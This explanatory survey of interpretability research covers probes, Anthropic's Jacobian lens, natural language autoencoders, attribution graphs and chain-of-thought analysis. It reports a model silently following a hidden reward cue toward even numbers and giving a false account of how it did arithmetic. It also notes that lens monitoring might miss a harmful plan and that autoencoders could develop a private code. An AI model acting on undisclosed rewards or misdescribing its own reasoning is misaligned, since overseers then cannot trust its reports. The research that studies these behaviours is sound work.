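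The case also shows that a probe can succeed without fully revealing what a network's internal states represent. Simple probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, had done badly at telling black discs from white ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes did well at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had been tracking the discs in those terms. Li's more flexible probes had been able to tell black from white because they could convert those terms into colors.

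### The Jacobian lens

Researchers knew which facts to look for in Othello, but they often do not in a general language model, and training a probe for every guess would be slow. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method that avoids this by testing every word in the model's vocabulary at once. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, looks for states that would make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text.

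The Jacobian matrix, written ∂h_final/∂h_layer, is a table of how much each number in the last layer's residual stream changes when a number in a middle layer's stream changes slightly. It covers effects at the same position in the text and at later ones. These sensitivities can be calculated using calculus, without changing the stream itself. Multiplying a small change in the middle layer by this matrix gives its approximate effect on the last layer.

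For a single prompt, the matrix mixes the model's general tendency to put a state into words with whatever it happens to be doing with that state in that sentence. The lens therefore uses an average over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

where E stands for the average. Each layer has its own J, which researchers need to calculate only once.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, which estimates what h would on average contribute to the last layer. They rescale the result and multiply it by W, the table with which the model itself scores the tokens in its vocabulary. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1:

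lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list of words. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, h is (2, 1), and J leaves the first number unchanged and triples the second, giving (2, 3). If W scores "ant" by the first number and "spider" by the second, then "spider" ranks first, by 3 to 2 (ignoring the rescaling). An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h, as if the remaining layers changed nothing, so it would rank "ant" first.

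The lens also assigns each word a direction in the layer's activations, v, and this makes it possible to exchange two concepts. The researchers work out how much of v(spider) and v(ant) the activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave everything at right angles to both directions untouched. With amounts a and b, the new activation is

h_new = h + (b − a) · v(spider) + (a − b) · v(ant)

If h contained 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it now contains 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The model then completes its pass as usual.

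### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer was 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens listed it at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" at those layers, the top answer became 6.

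They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" simply contains some "8", so that the swap inserts the new answer directly, because both swaps should then start to work at the same depth. Results on arithmetic were similar. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 about eight hundredths of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers.

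The model also uses the same states to answer different questions. The same swap of "France" for "China" could change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen questions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, swaps of this kind succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. This is less impressive than the spider result, but harder to explain as an effect limited to one question.

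In a further comparison, the researchers built a probe for the hidden intermediate concept in 90 prompts without using the lens. They then split the probe's direction into a part that the lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also held the lens part fixed, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent of trials. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had little influence on the answer except through the lens part.

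A representation can also be present during several tasks but guide the model in only some of them. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or just continue the passage. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with the "French" one changed the named language to French and the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A claim that a model "uses" a representation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

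Something outside the lens must therefore keep the continuation in Spanish. Line breaks must also depend on something outside the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had. Consistent with this, suppressing the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero. The model remained about as good as before at judging whether a review was positive or whether a sentence was grammatical.

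These results show that at least some states meet the three tests. The "spider" state carries information about the animal, the model later uses it to calculate the number of legs, and after the swap the model answers as if a false description of the animal were true. One could still object that the altered state isn't really mistaken, because nothing matters to a language model in the way food matters to a bacterium. That objection is about what gives a state its function. Whether such states amount to beliefs is a further question.

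### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximation. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads) shows up as two separate words. Its output is also an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts that have no one-word name, or meaning they failed to recognise.

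The lens detects almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because nothing there is ready to be put into words or because the averaged matrix works badly so far from the output. The researchers also cannot predict which tasks will depend on the lens directions, or explain what causes a concept to enter them. They warn that a habit reinforced by training might bypass the lens, so monitoring the lens alone would not rule out a harmful plan.

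Some of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026 that certain positions in a text contribute very noisy sensitivities, and that the original method weights all positions equally. Their revised version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

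### Could something simpler explain the results?

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts the paper's central scientific claim, restating it as the claim that a model has a "cognitive space" where it keeps some intermediate results during a pass. Nanda distinguishes this space from the set of directions that the lens finds, and considers the lens a useful but imperfect way to access the space.

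Nanda considered two simpler explanations of the swaps. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might detect a general Frenchness and, in parallel, that the question asks for a capital, and add the two together to get "Paris" without first working out "France". Alternatively, the directions for France and Paris might be so similar that swapping one partly swaps the other. Nanda argues that under either explanation, swapping the answer (Paris) in the middle layers should work about as well as swapping the intermediate step (France). In the Claude models, swapping the intermediate step worked considerably better in those layers, so Nanda rejected both explanations.

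Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from only 25 short prompts. The experiments on translation and misspelt words replicated, and telling the model to keep a topic in mind had some of the expected effect. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thought might be due to mistakes in the replication or the weaker model. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate answer had some effect, but swapping the final answer always had more.

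The Frenchness explanation predicts that last result. Nanda suspected that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs, such as France and Paris, that are related by simple addition. If so, a model may take the second step separately for hard questions and skip it for easy ones. The evidence for a sequence of steps is therefore good for the Claude models but still weak for Qwen.

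Nanda left open whether the space resembles the workspace that some neuroscientists find in the brain, and how often the lens lists concepts that play no part in the model's processing. Nanda expects the lens to help auditors more in suggesting explanations than in confirming them. Experiments in which the model writes a long answer after an intervention are especially hard to interpret. If researchers suppress "test" and the model stops behaving as if someone were testing it, they may have removed a thought, or they may only have stopped the model from writing a word that would have affected the rest of its answer.

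Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and colleagues (2026), another group of invited reviewers, accept in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* that the study found representations available for report and reasoning. But they worry that the lens, which picks out directions by their effect on later words, would be likely to find influential ones even if they had little else in common. Some directions might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, through separate mechanisms. The reviewers therefore want more evidence before concluding that the directions belong to a single system. Their doubt doesn't affect the spider result, which requires only one representation and one use of it.

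### A workspace without loops

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and that we become conscious of information when a network of long-range connections makes it available to all of them. Two of the theory's main developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), commented on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They found many similarities between Claude and the brain but also stressed how differently the two behave over time.

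When a person becomes aware of a picture or a sound, brain activity rises suddenly about a quarter of a second after the stimulus begins. The activity amplifies itself and spreads, and loops between distant regions keep it going. A stimulus too weak to reach awareness produces a wave of activity that soon dies away. The brain also remains active when nothing is happening around it.

A single pass through a language model has none of these loops. The calculation goes through each layer once, and later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache see this near absence of self-sustaining activity as a key difference, though they mention two partial substitutes. Layers work one after another, so depth can serve some of the purposes that time serves in a brain, as it did when 21, 42 and 49 appeared in turn. And a model that writes a long answer takes its own earlier words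 as input, which creates a kind of loop.

Gurnee and colleagues add that this outer loop is narrow, because the model writes only one token per pass. But its attention mechanism can retrieve internal states from earlier positions in the text at full precision, so the model doesn't need to keep those states active in the way that a person has to keep rehearsing a telephone number to remember it.

In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown a sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the model's supposed workspace. In response, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of the inputs for two countries. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country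 or the other and flipped between them at a threshold. Dehaene and Naccache accepted this as a sign of limited capacity, but thought it was still unclear whether the limits are like those in people.

Van Gelder's main argument about the Watt governor relied on the arms and the engine influencing each other. It does not apply to the "spider" state, because within a pass an earlier layer produces that state and a later layer uses it without influencing the earlier layer.

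### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words cannot express "the user is probably testing me" very well. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026, produce whole sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

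L = E‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The researchers measure success by comparing L with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than that guess, and 1 means it recovers the activation perfectly. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30 per cent of the error from guessing the average.

Nothing in this training rewards true sentences, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried the real message. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions are readable partly because the researchers first trained both copies on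 text summaries written by another Claude model.

Editing a description of a model's internal state can also test whether the model uses the information described. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit and carrots. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted both versions of the description into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. When they added it strongly enough, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

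Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. Because the edit did not name the answer it produced, this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

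Some descriptions have also led researchers to discoveries they could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. If the descriptions were right, this was a naturally occurring case of misrepresentation, because the model's internal state was wrong about the user.

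But the descriptions often get details wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a chronicle that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, and this rate stayed roughly the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved. General themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

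These checks work for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, but not for claims about what the model is thinking. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer the question and the likely answer from an activation and then invent plausible steps between them. It could therefore produce a convincing account of the model's reasoning even if the model had guessed.

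For this reason, the researchers treat the descriptions as leads to check with other methods. In one case, they rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that answer rather than the tool's. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an answer, supported this account.

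### Must a model think in features?

The Jacobian lens is used to find directions that correspond to words, and much other interpretability research also treats an activation as a sum of separate features with one meaning each. Good evidence supports a modest version of this idea, since researchers have found many directions that correspond to recognisable concepts and change behaviour in the expected way. The strong feature hypothesis holds that all of a model's computation consists of operations on such features, and therefore that a large enough catalogue of them would describe everything the model does.

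It can be hard to decide which features belong in the catalogue. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features describe this completely. A method that allows more features may instead find nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Those nine don't show that the model combines colours with shapes, so a longer catalogue can be a worse explanation. Similarly, "dog" could be one feature or a collection of features for different breeds.

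Some concepts also need more than one direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions, and use it to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. If the whole circle counts as a feature, then a feature is no longer a single direction that is more or less active. Other states may have a clear role in a calculation without corresponding to anything in the text, like a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. A researcher who looked only at the sentences that activate such a state might never work out what it was for.

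A deeper objection is that a system can know how to do something without representing what it knows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program whose designer said it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The tendency came from many other parts working together. Dennett also argued that not all knowledge can be explicitly represented. If a player had to consult an internal rule to move a knight, something would have to apply that rule, and if applying each rule required another, the player would never move. At some point, the system must be built to do the right thing without consulting a rule.

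Defenders of features can reply that any computation leaves intermediate results somewhere, and that a direction that looks meaningless may stand for something people have no word for. This is possible, but it makes the strong hypothesis hard to refute. Its defenders could make it easier to test by specifying in advance what kind of network structure would count against it.

These objections don't undermine the result about the spider, which depends only on the modest version. The strong version matters to anyone who hopes to show that a model is safe by listing its features and finding none that is dangerous. Such a list could miss dangerous behavior that no feature represents, just as someone who searched Dennett's chess program for a state meaning "get the queen out early" would find none, even though the program does bring its queen out early.

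## What does tracing a single answer through a model show?

The Jacobian lens detected 21 while Claude Opus 4.5 was computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but it didn't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17. The model could have retrieved a memorized sum, counted up from 17, or added the digits and carried a 1, and the lens might have listed 21 in each case.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda separates variable interpretability, which finds the features in which a model stores its intermediate results, from algorithm interpretability, which finds the circuits that compute them. Only an algorithm describes a process, because a list of stored values leaves out how the model gets from one value to the next. The process it describes is made of representations, so the description still relies on what the model's states stand for and is not a process account in van Gelder's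 sense.

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for recovering such steps. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the words of one prompt led, feature by feature, to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

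### Building an attribution graph

The researchers begin by replacing part of the network with something easier to read. A single neuron in an MLP step often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP steps using a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features at layer n are

a(n) = JumpReLU(E(n) · x(n))

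where x(n) is the residual stream at that layer, E(n) is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP's output then adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

MLP(n) ≈ D(1→n) · a(1) + … + D(n→n) · a(n)

where each D is another table of learned weights. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at an average token. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

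Because the imitation is not exact, the researchers add back the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs for each prompt, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other, and hold them fixed. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, and the direct effects of its features on one another add together.

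That makes it possible to measure how strongly a feature s affects a later feature t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of s, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct routes from s to t. If a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to t, it contributes 1. If "ends in 9" contributes 1.5, the total is 2.5, and t becomes active when its threshold is below 2.5.

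Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers convert each connection into a share of its target's total input and multiply the shares along every path. A feature that supplies half the input to a second feature, which in turn supplies 40 per cent of the input to the answer, has a 20 per cent influence by that path. The sum over all paths is

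B = S + S² + S³ + …

where S is the table of direct shares, S² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Discarding the features with little total influence typically removes nine-tenths of them and costs about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

The researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, an 18-layer test model smaller than Haiku had to complete the initials of "National Digital Analytics Group", and three of its features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The task only required knowing that the word begins with D, so the researchers treated the three features as a unit. They tried to automate this step but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

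The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the substitute. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

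These tests are less strict than they sound, because the intervention holds some layers fixed, which guarantees part of the agreement with the graph, and the researchers usually choose the range of layers with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered 95. The graph shows that the model estimated the size of the sum and worked out its last digit separately and at the same time.

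For the sum's approximate size, features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 59 activate a feature for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". That feature activates another for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is off by 3, but any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer.

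The researchers call the feature for the pair 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let f(x, y) be how far the total exceeds the threshold when the model adds x and y. Then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

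because both sides contain the same contributions from 1, 2, 3 and 4. A feature that detected sums of 5 directly would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for one particular pair of digits avoids the problem, and later features can combine several such pairs.

The researchers could also check their labels unusually well in arithmetic, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They recorded when each feature was active across all of them and found that they had mislabelled some features on the basis of ordinary text. For example, they had taken a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of the text that tended to follow where it was active.

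Interventions mostly confirmed the two separate paths. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate largely intact, and suppressing the size features did not change the last digit. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But with "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. The graph correctly identified which features mattered for the last digit, but it was not precise enough to predict every wrong answer.

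Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a table of astronomical observations, in which a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, in which the model had to supply the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

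### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no carried 1.

The explanation is partly right, because the model does use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the tens digit came from the estimate near 92. The graph shows no carried 1, but because the graph is incomplete, that alone would be weak evidence that the model didn't carry. The interventions are stronger evidence. If the estimate had depended on a carry, it should have become less accurate when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, and it didn't.

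Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add in a different way, so its explanation need not match its method. The explanation therefore needs checking like any other claim about a mechanism. A single sum can't show that models always describe themselves wrongly. An explanation could be accurate if the states that produced the answer also influenced the explanation. Researchers could test for this by changing how the model calculates and seeing whether its explanation changes to match. The same question arises about the reasoning that models write before they answer.

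### Planning a rhyme

Some steps in a graph concern words that the model has not written yet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and the "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and find a rhyme when it reached the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

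The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan or the transcoder missed some of its plans.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning by tracing circuits in open-weight Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They required a plan both to cause the planned word to appear later and to shape the words that lead up to it. The largest model they traced met both conditions in simple sentences. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a".

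With couplets, by contrast, when Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent. But the altered second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original did. These models mostly retrieved the rhyme near the end of the second line, which is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku. The "rabbit" graph is therefore good evidence about some of Haiku's poems, but a poor guide to how language models in general write verse.

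### What the graphs leave out

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they had chosen themselves. They stress that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One cause of failure is that the method holds attention patterns fixed. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model drew on that word and not another. Similarly, when the model chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the letter B back to option B without showing how the model identified B as correct.

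Error nodes hide other steps, because researchers can trace their effects but not their causes. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, where zero would mean a perfect imitation. On the 18-layer model, the best uncorrected substitute chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, though the test left out tokens that the model predicted with high confidence. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malicious software, almost everything active over the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

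The graphs also show only active features, though an inactive one can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about somebody whose name it merely recognises, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers can find such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they first have to suspect that something is missing from the graph.

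Finally, the substitute may reach the same result by different means. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching the first feature off in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when they made the same change in the substitute and the real model, the results differed more with every layer.

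In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object more generally to substitutes. They argue that researchers introduce their own abstractions to make a model readable and may then mistake them for the model's. The mislabelled lookup feature shows that this can happen. Still, the label "ends in 6" led to a test that could have failed, and the resulting answer of 98 is hard to explain if the label exists only in the researchers' minds.

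### Improvements since the first graphs

Several of these gaps have since become smaller. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to explain attention patterns. Each attention step contains many units called heads, and each head scores how relevant one position is to another. Leaving aside some complications, the score is

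score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x(q) is the stream at the position that needs information, x(k) is the stream at a position that might supply it, and W is a table of the head's weights. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features, and the largest terms show why the head favoured that position.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to names, especially names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what those heads could detect at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at 1945, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. Error nodes still hid much of how the model recognised the correct date. In the new method, effects through the MLP steps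 also no longer simply add up, so its graphs may apply even more narrowly to a single prompt.

When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some of its attention heads responded to a match between "banana" and the colour, and others to a mismatch. Kamath and colleagues could change the answer from yes to no by replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to those heads. Surprisingly, Haiku did not seem to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the question.

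Another approach is to make the model easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes retraining GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, to use fewer attention connections. After retraining, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90 per cent of the attention effects on a connection in the graph. The simpler graph explains the retrained model, but the original may have worked differently.

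It has also become less clear that a substitute is needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons and gets results similar to those in one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject on a standard test. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features essentially correspond to individual neurons. If so, at least some of the units in the graphs come from the original model rather than from the transcoder's training.

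Better transcoders have brought smaller gains. Researchers often compare them by their replacement score, the fraction of the prompt's influence on the answer that travels entirely through readable features, without passing through an error node. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs beat a close competitor by 0.04 on this score. A higher score does not necessarily mean a more faithful substitute for the original model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by five organisations in August 2025, describe a transcoder for GPT-2 that they trained further to match the original model's predictions. The divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

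Researchers can now trace stored variables as well as words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the probability of the next token. Someone who found 21 partway through a calculation could use such a graph to look for the features that produced it. Interpretation still takes a lot of human work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group features automatically, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to a model that handles images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

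### One answer or a general behaviour?

A successful graph, tested by intervention, explains part of why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on a single run. A trace of 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The graph's attention patterns and error nodes also come from that one prompt, so the graph may not fit even a slightly different one.

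Extending the explanation to a general behaviour takes further evidence, and the researchers have a good deal of it for addition. They mapped the features over all 10,000 sums and examined connections between features that do not depend on the prompt. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed a feature for producing a number ending in 5. This evidence and the journal citation support a general but partial account of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

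Few other behaviours have a complete list of cases to check. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. Different features produced the same word in different contexts, so a graph for one prompt would not have revealed what the others had in common. Outside arithmetic, the connections that hold across prompts are also hard to interpret, because many features have strong connections to others that are never active at the same time.

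A general pattern may look different from the individual traces. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations on it. The graphs of individual sums contain lookup features instead. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders can break a geometric structure like this into many separate features, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. Researchers tend to discover such structures by comparing many related prompts, which a single graph doesn't allow.

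## How can reasoning that unfolds over many steps be explained?

An attribution graph explains a single token, but a language model may write thousands while it works on a hard problem. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Companies train reasoning models to write one before they answer, which Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes as showing their working. Even a graph for every token in the chain would leave part of the answer unexplained, because the model's choice of tokens depends partly on chance.

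### The text is part of the mechanism

Suppose a model makes a mistake in a calculation, and its next pass gives "So" a 70 per cent chance and "Wait" a 30 per cent chance. The software happens to pick "So", and the model goes on to reach a wrong answer. If the software had picked "Wait", the model might have gone back and found the mistake. The activations in that pass are the same whichever word is picked. A graph of the pass can therefore explain why "Wait" had a 30 per cent chance, but not why this run reached a wrong answer when another might have corrected the mistake.

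Each token the software picks also becomes part of the input to every later pass. The probability of a whole chain of thought, given a question q, is therefore a product with one factor for each token t:

p(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer A is a sum over every chain c that the model might write:

p(A | q) = Σ p(c | q) × p(A | q, c)

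An explanation of one chain covers one term of this sum. There are far too many possible texts to work through every term, but researchers can estimate the total by running the model many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

The text can also be part of the mechanism that produces the answer, as well as a record of the model's work. Someone who does long division on paper writes down each remainder because the next step needs it, and a smudged digit can spoil the result. A model can use its chain of thought in the same way. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the model has layers, it won't fit into a single pass, so the model has to write out intermediate results and use them in later steps.

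### Running the model again from a chosen sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that methods for explaining a single pass are too fine-grained for models that read their own output. They divide the chain of thought into sentences, because a sentence often corresponds to one step of reasoning, while a paragraph may mix several. They measure how much a sentence matters by rerunning the model with and without it.

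Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the seventh sentence of a model's reasoning is "Let me try this another way." Researchers keep the text through that sentence and let the model finish 100 times. It reaches A in 90 runs. They then cut the text just before the sentence, let the model write a different one, and again let it finish 100 times. It reaches A in 55 runs, so the original sentence raises the share of runs that reach A by 35 percentage points. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

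The new sentence has to differ in meaning from the old one. If half the replacements were paraphrases, the runs containing them would still reach A about 90 per cent of the time. The average would rise to 72.5 per cent, and the sentence would appear half as important as it is. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a separate language model to measure how far each replacement's meaning is from the original, and count only those that are further than usual.

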